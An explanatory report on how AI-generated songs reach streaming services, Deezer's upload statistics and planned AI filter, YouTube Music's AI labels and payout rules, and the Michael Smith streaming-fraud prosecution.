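# YouTube Music's labels and Deezer's filter for AI-generated songs (October 2026)

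## How AI-made songs reach streaming services and earn money

On 13 October 2026 the French music-streaming service Deezer announced a switch that will let listeners hide AI-generated music. The company plans to release it before the end of the year, according to Wendel (2026) in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. On 14 October YouTube Music, Google's streaming service, began labelling songs "primarily" created by generative AI, McNeal (2026) reported in *Hate AI songs?*. Both services now receive songs that a computer model composed, played and sang, and Deezer receives tens of thousands of them every day.

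### From a prompt to the catalogue

An AI-made song starts in a generator such as Suno or Udio. The user types a description (a style, a mood, perhaps some lyrics) and gets back a finished recording, usually with vocals. A track is fully AI-generated if a generative model produced all the music and any vocals, even if a person wrote the lyrics. A partly AI-generated track combines generated parts with human performance, such as a real singer over a generated backing. Deezer's published counts cover only fully AI-generated tracks.

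The song then goes to a distributor, a company that delivers recordings from artists and record labels to streaming services. The uploader supplies the audio file, a title and an artist name. The uploader or the distributor may also supply a declaration of how AI was used in the track. RouteNote, a distributor, says that since March 2026 labels and distributors have been able to attach a tag disclosing AI use when they deliver a song to Apple Music. It says Apple's newer rules require the tag when AI created a material portion of the content, and that this includes Suno and Udio songs.

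Distributors also look for fraud. *When AI Protects the Quebec Music Industry*, from the Quebec AI institute Mila, describes two models that a Mila intern built for the distributor LANDR. One examines uploaders' profiles. The other searches listening statistics for oddities, such as one device playing a song on a loop around the clock. LANDR's fraud rates soon fell below the platforms' limits. Neither model depends on whether a human made the song, so an AI track from an honest uploader should pass both.

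Once the file reaches the service, staff can trust the declaration or run a detection tool, which is software that judges from the audio whether a track was AI-generated. (A human-made track that the tool marks as AI-generated is a false positive.) If they do neither, the song joins the catalogue on the same terms as any other recording. It appears in search results, and the recommendation system may add it to listeners' mixes. Recommendations matter more than search for an unknown artist, because hardly anyone searches for an artist they have never heard of. The Star's *Deezer licenses AI music detection tool to French royalty agency Sacem* (2026) describes fraudsters who upload thousands of generated songs designed to trigger these recommendations.

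Some of these songs reach ordinary listeners. Deezer found that 43% of the users who join it from rival services already have AI-generated music in their playlists, Terroy reported for Reuters in June 2026. That figure presumably includes users with only one generated track among many hundreds.

### Many uploads, few plays

Deezer has published the longest-running count of AI uploads. It gave the first figure in January 2025, when it launched its detection tool (Deezer, 2025). It published updates that year in April (Deezer, 2025), September (Deezer, *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated*, 2025) and November (Deezer, 2025), and in 2026 in April (Deezer, *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music*, 2026) and July (Deezer, *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads*, 2026). The January 2026 figure comes from press coverage of Deezer's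 announcement in Music Business Worldwide's *60,000 AI tracks hit Deezer daily* (2026), and The Star reported the same number and share.

| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks per day | Share of deliveries | All other tracks per day (calculated) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 | Deezer |
| April 2025 | over 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 | Deezer |
| September 2025 | over 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 | Deezer |
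| November 2025 | over 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 | Deezer |
| January 2026 | over 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 | Music Business Worldwide |
| April 2026 | almost 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 | Deezer |
| July 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% at the June peak | 90,000 | Deezer |

The calculated column is approximate because Deezer rounds its figures. Deliveries of music not made by AI have stayed between roughly 75,000 and 100,000 a day throughout, so almost all the growth in what Deezer receives is AI music.

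The highest figure in the series, "over 50%", describes peak days, so the share on an average day may be a little under half. Wendel repeated the July numbers in October, which could mean either that uploads levelled off over the summer or that nobody had updated the figure.

Deezer's running total does not quite match its daily counts either. The company detected 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025 and over 42 million between January 2025 and August 2026. That leaves nearly 29 million for the first eight months of 2026, or close to 120,000 a day, well above any daily figure it has published. Deezer may have rescanned older uploads with an improved tool, but this is a guess. It has also sold licences to its detection technology since January 2026, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking large.

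Apple's figure is a useful check on Deezer's. Oliver Schusser, a vice-president at Apple Music, told Billboard in April 2026 that more than a third of monthly uploads there were fully AI-generated, according to MacRumors' *Apple Music to Label AI-Generated Songs*. Apple has its own detection system, separate from Deezer's, and its figure is roughly similar to Deezer's 44% for the same month.

AI music makes up a much smaller share of listening than of uploads. Schusser put it at under 0.5% of listening on Apple Music, and Deezer puts it at 1–3% of streams. Part of the gap exists because the upload share covers only new deliveries, while the listening share covers everything people play, including decades of older songs. New human-made tracks from unknown artists also get few plays. Still, Deezer reports that most of the AI tracks it receives are never streamed.

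Deezer attributes the low figure to its policy of keeping detected AI tracks out of recommendations. The policy probably helps, but Apple's share is even lower, so unless Apple also holds such tracks back, weak demand must explain much of the low figure.

Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) found no sustained rise in listening to match the rise in uploads. Deezer's releases, however, put AI music at about 0.5% of streams in September and November 2025 and at 1–3% by April 2026, at least double the earlier share. Most of those streams did not come from people, so the increase does not show that more people were listening.

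### The royalty pool and streaming fraud

Each streaming service puts a share of its revenue into a royalty pool and divides it among rights holders, usually in proportion to streams, rather than paying a fixed price per play. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told The Star that its pool is 70% of subscriber revenue. *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), a criminal indictment from the US Department of Justice, describes two pools in the American system. One pays songwriters and publishers through collecting organisations, and the other pays performers and record companies through labels and distributors. A single stream often earns less than a cent.

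The royalty pool depends on what subscribers and advertisers pay, and it does not grow when somebody plays more songs. So every extra stream of one track slightly lowers what all the other tracks earn. Streaming fraud, the use of bots or other fake listening to collect royalties, therefore steals from other musicians more than from the service. Money that goes to scammers leaves less to share with everyone else, as Cooke (2026) writes in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*.

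Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. It had given the figure as up to 70% in its releases that autumn. "Up to" is vague, and Deezer does not say in these releases how it tells a bot from a fan, but in its April 2026 release it dropped the hedge and wrote simply of 85%. (The Star reported that Deezer had removed up to 85% of the *fraudulent* AI streams, which is a different claim and does not match Deezer's own wording.)

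As an illustration, suppose a pool of €1,000,000 covers 100 million streams in a month, and 2 million of those streams (2%) are of AI tracks. Each stream is worth one cent.

| What the service does | AI streams that count | All streams that count | AI tracks earn | A human artist with 1 million streams earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for every stream | 2,000,000 | 100,000,000 | €20,000 | €10,000 |
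| Removes the fraudulent 85% of AI streams | 300,000 | 98,300,000 | about €3,050 | about €10,173 |
| Excludes all AI tracks | 0 | 98,000,000 | €0 | about €10,204 |

In the second row, the AI tracks earn slightly more than 15% of €20,000 because the same pool is shared among fewer streams, so each one is worth a little more. The example assumes that all the human-made streams are genuine and that the service pays in strict proportion to streams. Neither is quite true of Deezer, whose own payment model is meant to favour the music fans value most.

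At this level of listening, removing fraud recovers almost €17,000 of the €20,000, and the artist with a million streams gains €173. Refusing to pay for any AI music at all brings that artist another €31. These sums would change a lot if AI music won a large real audience. CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy estimated that nearly 25% of creators' revenues, as much as €4 billion, would be at risk by 2028. Deezer took part in their study and often cites it. A loss on that scale would require far more AI listening than Deezer or Apple has reported so far, or large losses outside streaming.

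Deezer's data also suggest that most fake listening in 2025 went to tracks its tool did not class as fully AI-generated, even though 85% of streams of AI tracks were fraudulent. Across the whole catalogue, 8% of streams that year were fraudulent. If AI tracks made up about 0.5% of all streams, as Deezer reported that autumn, then fake plays of AI tracks came to around 0.4% of all streams, or a twentieth of the fraud. If AI tracks made up 3%, the top of the later range, their fake plays would account for about a third of the fraud.

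### The Michael Smith case

The prosecution of Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, shows in detail why a fraudster would want AI songs even though bots can play any song. The account below follows the indictment, whose claims were allegations when it was filed. Smith later pleaded guilty to one count.

Smith's scheme ran from about 2017 to 2024. He bought email addresses in bulk and paid people to register accounts under invented names on services such as Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music. He favoured family plans, because they cost less per account. Software on rented cloud computers then played his songs without pause. In an email to himself in October 2017 he worked out the yield:

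- 52 cloud accounts with 20 bots each made 1,040 bots.
- Each bot could play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 streams.
- At half a cent per stream, that came to $3,307.20 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

He did not have enough songs. Enormous play counts on a few tracks would alert the services, but spreading the same plays over tens of thousands of tracks would leave each with too few to look suspicious. "I can't run the bots without content," he wrote to an associate in 2019. He had tried using a music publicist's catalogue and selling fake streams to other musicians, but neither gave him enough material.

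In 2018 Smith began working with the head of an AI music company. Under a February 2019 contract, the company would supply between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month in return for $2,000 or 15% of their streaming revenue, whichever was greater. The files arrived with random strings of letters and numbers for names. Smith replaced these with randomly generated titles, such as "Zygotic Washstands", and artist names, such as "Calm Baseball". By June 2019 he reported 88 million streams in total and about $110,000 a month. In one month of 2023 his bots produced 80.9 million streams, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). That is around 2.7 million a day, four times his 2017 estimate.

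In October 2018 a distributor told Smith that several services had reported abuse and that it planned to take his releases down. He denied the abuse, and denied it again when a streaming service raised the matter in 2019. Music Business Worldwide reported that the Mechanical Licensing Collective, the American non-profit that pays out some of the songwriters' royalties, identified the fraud early and challenged him. The scheme nevertheless lasted about seven years.

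According to the indictment, Smith took in more than $10 million. On 19 March 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to return about $8 million. On 6 October 2026 Judge John G. Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had wanted a sentence closer to four years. Cooke describes Smith's conviction as the first of a streaming fraudster in the United States; Danish authorities had already brought a case in Denmark.

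Royalties came from a shared pool, so Smith's net gain came from everyone else with a song on those services. He put some money back in by spending about $1.3 million of the proceeds on debit cards to pay for the bots' subscriptions and promote the scheme, but he took out several times that amount. His lawyers argued that the scam had not really affected any artists or songwriters, but it did cost each of them a tiny amount.

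Smith needed a business partner to get his songs, but anyone with an account can now get comparable output from Suno or Udio. This is a large part of why Deezer believes that most people who upload fully AI-generated tracks do so to commit fraud. The share of fake streams supports that belief but doesn't prove it, because a few heavy users of bots could produce most of the streams while thousands of hobbyists upload most of the songs. A hobbyist's song that nobody plays would not appear in the stream count.

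### Five responses open to a service

A streaming service can act on AI music at several points along the route from upload to payment.

The mildest measure is an AI label, a notice that a track, album or artist profile is AI-generated. Deezer has shown one on albums since June 2025, when it introduced what it called the first such system in streaming (Deezer, 2025). A label doesn't change where a song appears. For example, Bonggolto (2026) points out in *YouTube Music adds AI labels as synthetic songs flood streaming* that YouTube Music tags tracks without removing them from anyone's feed. A label affects a song's royalties only if people who see the label stop listening, and it has no effect on bots.

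An AI filter, such as the one Deezer plans to add, is a setting that hides AI-generated music from listeners who turn it on. It doesn't change other listeners' search results, so its effect on royalties depends on how many people use it and how much AI music they would otherwise have played.

Removal from recommendations applies to all listeners, whether or not they asked for it. The track stays in the catalogue and in search results, but the service's algorithms stop suggesting it and its editors leave it out of playlists. Deezer has done this since 2025. Removal cuts off the easiest way for an unknown song to find a real audience, but it does little about a scheme like Smith's, because bots play whatever their owner tells them to.

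Exclusion from payouts means that the service leaves certain streams out when it divides the pool. It can exclude individual streams or whole tracks. Deezer excludes fraudulent streams of any recording, human or AI, which requires examining only the pattern of plays. It does not exclude every AI track, so a genuine play of a generated song still counts. Excluding all AI tracks, as in the last row of the example, would require the service to know how each song was made, and a human musician whose song was mistaken for AI would lose their income.

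The last option is a ban, where the service refuses AI tracks on delivery or deletes them once it has found them. Deezer has moved partway toward a ban. In July 2026 it announced that it would take down AI tracks used for streaming fraud, along with any that nobody had streamed for at least six months. The second rule could remove more tracks than the first, because most of the AI tracks delivered to Deezer are never played.

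## YouTube Music's label for AI-generated songs

On 14 October 2026, YouTube Music began rolling out an AI label on its player page, the screen shown while a song plays. Tapping the label opens a menu with a short explanation, such as McNeal's example, "This audio was altered or fully generated using AI." YouTube also plans to bring the labels to its main app. Songs labeled on YouTube Music will then carry the label when they appear in videos, according to The A.V. Club's *YouTube to start sticking labels on AI-generated music*.

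The explanation doesn't distinguish a recording that a person made and a model altered from one that a model generated from scratch, and it doesn't identify the generated parts. The wording probably comes from YouTube's label for videos, which MiniMatters' *YouTube AI Content Labeling Update in May 2026* gives as "Sounds or visuals were altered or fully generated". "Altered" is useful for video, because people often use AI to change real footage, but less useful on a label that YouTube reserves for songs AI mostly created.

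### Listeners still can't hide the songs

The label is on the player page, so listeners learn that a song is AI-generated only after it starts. Someone playing a mix with their phone in a pocket may never find out. Listeners who notice the label can skip the song, but the next one may also be AI-generated.

Bonk (2026), in *YouTube Music adds new labels for AI-generated content*, responded to the launch by writing, "Now please let us hide all of it." The A.V. Club welcomed the label but thought it came very late from a company that had helped create the problem. It preferred the approach of Bandcamp, an online music store that banned AI-generated music in January 2026.

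YouTube says it labels AI-generated songs because listeners want transparency. That is a fair reason to label them, but it doesn't explain why listeners can't also have a filter. Waleed Diab, YouTube's global head of recorded music business development, gave a fuller defence in a December interview for *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* (Flynn, 2026). Diab said YouTube's philosophy is "not to de-platform or remove content entirely". Because the site grew through user uploads, he said, it is reluctant to ban a whole category of content that might find an audience.

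This addresses calls for a ban, but Bonk asked only for a way to hide the songs. A filter would leave them available to everyone who didn't switch it on.

A YouTube filter for AI-generated songs is unconfirmed. ROMBO Magazine's *YouTube Starts Labelling AI-Generated Music, With a Listener Filter Still to Come* (2026) credits the technology site TechCrunch with a report that YouTube is working on one, but this may well be a mistake. Deezer had announced such a filter the day before YouTube's launch, and a sentence about Deezer would be easy to misread in an article covering both companies. McNeal and The A.V. Club mention no YouTube filter in their reports on the launch, and Flynn doesn't list one among the measures YouTube had taken by December. ROMBO Magazine also notes that YouTube has given no date for bringing the labels to the main app, where most of the listening happens.

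### What "primarily" means

YouTube says the label goes on a song "created primarily using generative AI", which includes "using a generative model to create the composition and vocals" (quoted in Li, 2026, *YouTube Music rolling out AI labels in the Now Playing screen*).

The composition is the written music (its melody, chords and structure), and the vocals are the sung performance. YouTube's example is only one case, and an easy one, because these two parts make up most of what people notice in a pop song. A piano piece generated entirely by a model has no vocals, but it would be strange if YouTube left it unlabelled.

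"Primarily" suggests more than half, but YouTube's wording doesn't make clear what to measure. Suppose a songwriter writes the words and melody, then has a generator produce the singing and every instrument. YouTube would probably label this recording, but its example doesn't cover it, because the model created the vocals and not the composition. If a band instead plays and sings a song that a model composed, a label seems unlikely because the whole performance is human.

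McNeal points out that songs with minimal AI use could go unlabeled. Songs that use quite a lot of AI could too, as long as they aren't "primarily" AI-generated. A missing label therefore doesn't show that people made the whole song. AI may have made a smaller part of it, or YouTube may have failed to identify it as AI-generated.

YouTube's own wording from October is a better guide to the threshold than Flynn's looser paraphrase, which is that AI played "a significant role" in a song's creation. Flynn's version would include many more songs, including some where a model supplied only the drums and bass.

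### Declarations and detection tools

YouTube identifies AI songs with its own detection tools and with help from the companies that supply its recordings, which it calls music partners. Reports differ on what the partners contribute. The A.V. Club says they provide information, which could include uploaders' declarations, while ROMBO Magazine refers to the partners' own detection tools. Both could be right, since a distributor can ask the uploader whether a song was made with AI and also scan the file.

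ONErpm, a distributor, shows what a declaration can look like. Artists who upload a track there must choose one of four descriptions:

- created entirely by humans
- developed with AI assistance
- partially generated by AI
- fully generated by AI

Only the last clearly meets YouTube's threshold. "Partially generated" could mean that a model added some strings to a band's recording or made everything except the lead vocal. An uploader could honestly give either answer, and YouTube still couldn't tell whether AI "primarily" created the song.

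Declarations and detection tools also identify different songs. A detection tool can find generated recordings that nobody declared, but it can't detect that a model composed a song played by a real band. A declaration can reveal this if the uploader is honest, but streaming fraudsters have a strong incentive to lie.

The two will sometimes conflict, and YouTube then has to decide which to accept. On videos, where it has labelled AI content since 2024, it usually defers to the creator.

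### How YouTube's video rules reached music

According to McNeal, the music label follows the same principles as AI labels elsewhere on YouTube. The company announced the first of those rules in November 2023. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *YouTube to Crack Down on Deepfake Music and Add Generative AI Disclosure* (2023), explains that creators would have to disclose realistic content they had altered or generated, including with AI tools. YouTube would then add a label to the video's description panel. For some sensitive topics, it would put a more prominent label on the video player.

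The 2023 announcement also included a measure specifically for music, which let record labels and distributors ask YouTube to remove AI-generated music that mimicked an artist's singing or rapping voice. At first, only companies representing artists in YouTube's early AI music experiments could make these requests, according to YouTube's *Our approach to responsible AI innovation*. A request did not guarantee removal, because YouTube would consider whether the content was the subject of news reporting, analysis or critique of the synthetic vocals.

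The disclosure tool arrived in 2024. YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* exempted animation, special effects, clearly unrealistic scenes and the use of AI for production assistance. YouTube was mainly concerned that viewers might mistake generated footage for a real person, place or event. This test makes sense for a fake video of a tornado approaching a city, but it is awkward for a song, which usually doesn't depict an event that a listener could mistake for a real one.

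Until May 2026, the system relied heavily on what creators and their software disclosed. YouTube told viewers to expect an AI notice if the creator declared the AI use or made the video with one of YouTube's own generative tools, or if the file's Content Credentials indicated that AI produced the entire video. Content Credentials are secure metadata about how a file was made, and C2PA is the technical standard for them. YouTube sometimes also added labels itself to reduce the risk of harm to viewers, and creators could not remove these.

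In May YouTube began detecting AI videos automatically. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) says the company adds a label when the creator has not said whether they used AI and its systems find "significant photorealistic AI use". YouTube also made the labels easier to see by placing them directly below the player on long videos and over the picture on Shorts, its short videos. For animated, unrealistic or slightly altered videos, the label stays in the expanded description, where few viewers are likely to look.

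These changes did little for music because they focused on photorealistic visuals. A generated song playing over a still album cover contains no photorealistic footage to detect. A video with realistic AI footage could get a prominent label even if a human band had written and recorded the song. BGR's *YouTube Music Needs This One Key Tidal Feature*, which predates the October launch, noted that YouTube's labels focused on the video elements. The new music label covers the audio.

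YouTube has also added music to the main cases in its disclosure rules for creators. In April 2026, YouTube's *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content* covered material made with audio tools, but did not name music among its three main cases. The current rules, in *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, add a fourth case, using AI to create music that is the main focus of the video. If creators consistently fail to disclose AI use, YouTube may apply a label manually, remove their content or suspend them from its Partner Programme, through which creators earn money.

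### Three songs under the rules

The table applies YouTube's rules to three imaginary songs. The answers are inferences from the published wording, and YouTube may decide individual cases differently.

| How the song was made | AI label on YouTube Music | Disclosure if the artist uploads it as a video |
|---|---|---|
| A generator produced all the music and vocals | Yes, if YouTube identifies it | Required |
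| A person sings over a generated backing | Unclear | Probably required |
| A band plays and a person sings, with Auto-Tune on the voice | No | Probably not required |

The first song matches YouTube's example exactly. It would still match if the user had written the lyrics, because the model would have created the composition and vocals.

The vocals in the second song are human, so YouTube's example doesn't apply. Whether the song should be labeled depends largely on who wrote the melody. If the singer made it up over a generated beat, a person is responsible for much of what listeners will remember, and there is a good case for leaving the label off. The case is weaker if the model wrote the melody and the singer only performed it.

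The rules for videos are stricter here because they cover music that AI created fully or partially, not just "primarily". So the singer probably has to disclose the AI backing when uploading a video of the song, while YouTube Music could stream the same recording with no label. This difference fits badly with the idea that the two systems share the same principles. YouTube could fix it by stating how it treats songs that mix human and AI-generated parts.

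The third song uses Auto-Tune, software that corrects a singer's pitch. A person still composed and sang the song, so AI created neither the composition nor the vocals. The video rules exempt voice and audio repair, as well as effects that enhance previously recorded audio. They don't name pitch correction, but it fits either exemption.

Voice conversion is a harder case because a person performs the song, but a model then replaces their voice with a synthetic one while keeping the melody and timing. YouTube lets creators clone their own voices for voiceovers and dubs without disclosing it, but its list of exemptions doesn't mention singing.

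### Who can correct a wrong label

Detection tools make mistakes, so it matters whether a musician can get a label removed. When YouTube automatically labels a video, it notifies the creator in YouTube Studio, its website and app for managing uploads. A creator who thinks the label is wrong can answer "No" to the question about AI use.

However, creators can't change the disclosure on content made with YouTube's own AI tools, content that contains C2PA metadata, or content that YouTube labeled after a manual review. In the first two cases, YouTube has good technical evidence of how the content was made. The third lets YouTube deal with creators who answer "No" dishonestly.

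It isn't clear that musicians can use this procedure for songs on YouTube Music. Somebody who uploads a music video to their own channel can answer the question in YouTube Studio. But many recordings reach YouTube from a record label or distributor. These companies deliver Art Tracks, which typically show the album cover while the recording plays, through a separate data feed. An artist whose song arrives this way doesn't fill in the upload form.

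The published procedure covers only uploads through YouTube Studio. If YouTube wrongly labels a song that came from a distributor, the artist would presumably have to ask the distributor to resolve the error. This could be slow, particularly for independent musicians who use a cheap distributor with thousands of other customers. The artist and YouTube might also agree on how a song was made but disagree about the label because they interpret "primarily" differently.

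### Payouts, voices and recommendations since December

A mistaken label may hurt a musician's reputation, but in October it had no announced effect on their income. YouTube had said in May that a disclosure alone doesn't affect a video's recommendations or its eligibility to earn money. On 4 December 2026, YouTube announced that it was "currently rolling out" changes to exclude fully AI tracks from subscription payouts (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*).

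These tracks can no longer earn royalties from the pool funded by subscribers' fees, although Diab told Flynn that they could still earn advertising revenue, which comes from plays by free listeners. The exclusion would have reduced the earnings of Michael Smith, whose bots used paid accounts on YouTube Music and other services, but only if YouTube had recognised his songs as AI-generated. A fraudster could respond by moving the bots to free accounts.

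Human musicians will gain little from the exclusion as long as subscribers play so little AI music. If AI music's share of plays on YouTube Music is as low as the share Apple reports, the musicians' income from the pool would rise by at most about half a percent. Michael Nash, the chief digital officer of Universal Music Group, nevertheless called the exclusion "a very meaningful step". Universal gains directly because its artists share in the pool, and it would gain more if AI music became popular with subscribers.

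The exclusion applies to tracks that are "fully AI", which sounds narrower than the label's "primarily". A song could therefore carry the label and still earn subscription money. Of the three songs in the table, only the first should lose its payouts. Diab's announcement doesn't specify how much human work takes a track out of the "fully AI" category. If a few seconds of real guitar are enough, people who make money from generated songs will add them to keep their payouts.

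The change also gives uploaders a reason to lie. When ONErpm began asking artists about AI use, it assured them that their answers were for information only and would not affect their royalties. If YouTube uses such answers to decide which tracks to exclude, uploaders who admit that a track is fully generated will lose subscription income. Answering "partially generated" would protect that income unless a detection tool caught the lie. YouTube will then have to rely more on detection, which could cost human musicians money if it wrongly flags their songs.

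#### Imitated voices

The second December measure is a tool that searches YouTube for AI-generated imitations of an artist's singing voice. It works only for artists who opt in. When it finds a match, the artist or their representative can leave it up or ask YouTube to remove it. YouTube already had a similar tool for finding AI-generated videos that use a participating artist's face.

Record labels and distributors have been able to request removals of this kind since the 2023 policy, but they had to find the imitations first, which is a lot of work for a large company. Sony Music had asked streaming platforms to take down more than 135,000 songs by fraudsters who used AI to impersonate its artists, according to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos*. Automatic scanning should help most with imitations that the artist's label would not have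 found.

Diab compares the tool with Content ID, the system YouTube built almost 20 years ago to let rights holders control the use of their music. Content ID turned unauthorised uses into income for them. Artists can't yet earn money from the imitations the voice tool finds, although Diab suggested to Flynn that this might come later. For now, an artist who leaves an imitation up gets at most some publicity.

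The tool and the AI label deal with different problems. The label shows listeners that a model produced the singing, but not whether the model copied a particular singer, and it gives that singer no control. The tool looks only for AI-generated content, so a human impersonator should not trigger it.

#### Recommendations

YouTube has also been recommending low-quality AI-generated music less often, both on its main site and on YouTube Music. Flynn describes this change as already under way by December. It came after Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief executive, promised at the start of 2026 to make tackling low-quality AI content a top priority for the company.

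This partly addresses the complaint that labelled songs stay in people's feeds. Listeners should hear fewer bad AI songs without changing any settings. But it won't satisfy listeners who want to avoid AI music altogether, because YouTube is reducing only the AI music it considers low-quality. Deezer, by contrast, doesn't recommend any track it detects as fully AI-generated.

Diab defended the narrower approach in the interview with Flynn, saying that musicians who use AI products to assist their creativity should still be able to earn revenue and appear in recommendations. Diab gave Lyria, Google's own music generator, as an example of such a product. Google therefore has a commercial reason to keep AI-assisted music welcome on YouTube, though plenty of musicians with no stake in Lyria would agree with Diab. But "low-quality" is a much vaguer standard than "fully AI". A musician whose AI-assisted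 song stops appearing in recommendations will find it hard to tell whether YouTube judged it low-quality or listeners just didn't like it.

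## Deezer's switch for hiding AI-generated music

On 13 October 2026, Deezer announced a switch that filters AI-generated music out of search. When a listener turns it on, search results will leave out fully AI-generated tracks, their albums and "the related artists". Turning it off will bring them back. Deezer plans to release the switch worldwide before the end of 2026, according to Wendel, who wrote the company's announcement.

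"Related artists" here almost certainly means the artists credited with the AI tracks, which is how Nehrkorn (2026) understood it in *Deezer lässt KI-Musik per Schalter verstummen* for the German trade magazine MusikWoche. Streaming services often use the term for similar artists, but under this reading a human singer shouldn't disappear from search just because her fans also play AI music.

Wendel also promises more broadly that users can remove fully AI-generated music "completely from their streaming experience". *Deezer Will Let Listeners Completely Filter Out AI Music* (Bonk, 2026) also uses the word "completely" in its headline. But Deezer has named only search as a part of the service where the switch will hide this music.

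As of 7 December 2026, just over three weeks before Deezer's deadline, no launch had been confirmed in any country. Deezer hasn't said whether the switch will be on or off by default, but its wording implies that it will be off. Wendel writes that users get the effect "by activating the new toggle", and Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, calls it an option for people who want it.

A worldwide release may not reach every app at once. When Deezer introduced its AI label in June 2025, users found it in the web player and mobile apps, but some couldn't see it in the desktop app until later that summer.

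### What Deezer already did

Deezer introduced its detection tool in January 2025 and its "AI-generated content" tag on albums that June. In *Deezer Just Rolled Out the World’s First AI Music Tagging System*, a post on Deezer's forum, community manager Jaime.Deezer (2025) announced the tag and the exclusion of AI tracks from algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists.

The tool had detected over 42 million fully AI-generated tracks by August 2026, and Deezer had tagged over 14 million albums by October. That is about three tracks per album, so many of these "albums" are probably singles or other short releases. The switch may hide far fewer than 42 million tracks once Deezer carries out its July plan to delete the unplayed ones.

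Listeners can already block an artist from a menu on the artist's profile. This works for an artist they have come across and disliked, but nobody can block millions of albums this way.

Forum users asked for stronger measures against AI music more than a year before the announcement. In August 2025, one wanted a setting that would stop it "from ever playing on anything I listen to". Others asked for an account-level opt-out or for Deezer to remove AI music altogether. Another user replied that an extra button was unnecessary because Deezer's recommendations already left AI music out.

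That is a fair point for somebody who mostly listens to Deezer's own mixes, but it doesn't help someone who searches for "blues ballads" and picks an unfamiliar name from the results. The table shows where that person could come across a track that Deezer has already identified as fully AI-generated.

| Where the listener finds the track | Switch off | Switch on |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic recommendations | Already excluded | Already excluded |
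| Deezer's editorial playlists | Already excluded | Already excluded |
| Search results | Shown | Hidden |
| The listener's own saved songs | Available | Not stated |
| Playlists made by other listeners | Available | Not stated |
| A direct link to the track or album | Available | Not stated |

### One search, with the switch off and on

Suppose a listener named Ana hears a song by Enlly Blue, a well-known AI act, and wants to find it on Deezer. The details below come from a forum user's report in November 2025 and Deezer's description of the switch, so the finished feature may work differently.

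With the switch off, Ana searches for the name and gets an artist profile, albums and songs. When she opens the album *Softly Floating*, she sees the AI tag. If she goes straight to a song, she may miss it. The forum user, on the iPhone app, found the tag on the album page but not on the song, and called this a serious problem for anyone who listens to playlists or shuffles their music. Ana can still play the song, save it or send it to a friend.

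With the switch on, the same search should return no Enlly Blue profile and none of the albums or songs that Deezer has identified as AI-generated. Ana may see human-made songs with similar titles instead. She may also think she misspelled the name or that Deezer doesn't carry the artist. Deezer could prevent this confusion by saying that the filter has hidden some results, but it hasn't said whether it will.

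The forum user also found that "Through My Soul", a single by the same act, had no AI tag. If Deezer still hasn't tagged it, a filter that works release by release would leave it in Ana's results. Hiding the whole artist would remove it even if the tool missed it, because Deezer already has good evidence about Enlly Blue from the tagged album.

According to *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* (Houghton, 2026), a major record company's leaked report rated Deezer the most consistent labeller among the big services but also found unlabelled AI tracks there. Deezer replied that uploaders can use special tools to strip the traces of AI from a recording, and that a future update would probably catch these tracks. Until then, the switch can hide them only if it hides the artist because of other releases.

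### Human artists with one flagged track

The rule that would help with Enlly Blue could seriously harm a human musician. If a band with ten albums used a generator to make a one-minute interlude for its latest record, Deezer could hide only the interlude, the album that contains it, or all of the band's music.

Hiding only the interlude would be the fairest result. But Deezer labels whole albums, and the forum post says the labels cover albums that "include" fully AI-generated tracks. If the switch uses the same labels, eleven songs that the band played itself could disappear from search along with the interlude. Deezer (2026) says it tags albums rather than individual tracks to reduce errors. This makes sense if Deezer looks for evidence across several tracks before tagging an album, but less so if one track is enough.

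Hiding the band would be much worse. It would also give impersonators, who sometimes upload AI songs under a real musician's name, a new way to harm that musician. If one of those songs reached the musician's profile and Deezer counted it against them, the musician would disappear from the searches of everyone who had turned on the switch.

Deezer could avoid most of this by hiding an artist only when nearly all of their releases carry the AI tag. It may plan to do so, but it has published no threshold and no way for musicians to appeal against being hidden. Even if the tool wrongly tags fewer than one in 10,000 human-made tracks, as Deezer says, occasional errors are likely.

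### Saved songs, shared playlists and links

Many people have saved AI-generated songs without knowing it. Deezer found that of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026, nearly 57%, or about 30,000, already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists.

If the switch deleted those songs, some listeners would lose music they liked, and turning the switch off might not restore it. Leaving the songs alone would be safer, but listeners who had asked to avoid AI music would keep hearing it. Deezer could keep the songs in place and skip them while the switch is on, which would also fit its promise that the switch is reversible.

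The same approach could work for a friend's playlist. The playlist itself would stay the same, and only the person with the switch on would skip the AI tracks. Direct links are harder to judge. Someone who taps a link to a song has asked for it more clearly than someone who comes across it in a long playlist, so a warning with a "play anyway" button may be better than a blank page.

Deezer can call the switch complete only if it settles these cases. As announced, the switch makes AI music harder to find, but a listener who turns it on could still hear an AI song from their own library.

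### Why partly AI-generated songs stay

The switch hides only fully AI-generated tracks, so a song with a human singer and an AI-generated backing should still appear in search.

Wendel doesn't explain this limit, but there are good reasons for it. Deezer's tool looks for small artifacts that generative models leave in the audio. These can show that a model produced sound in the recording, but not who wrote the words, who chose among different versions or how long someone spent on the arrangement. A filter for partly AI-generated songs would need a rule about how much AI is too much, and the audio often wouldn't contain enough information to apply it.

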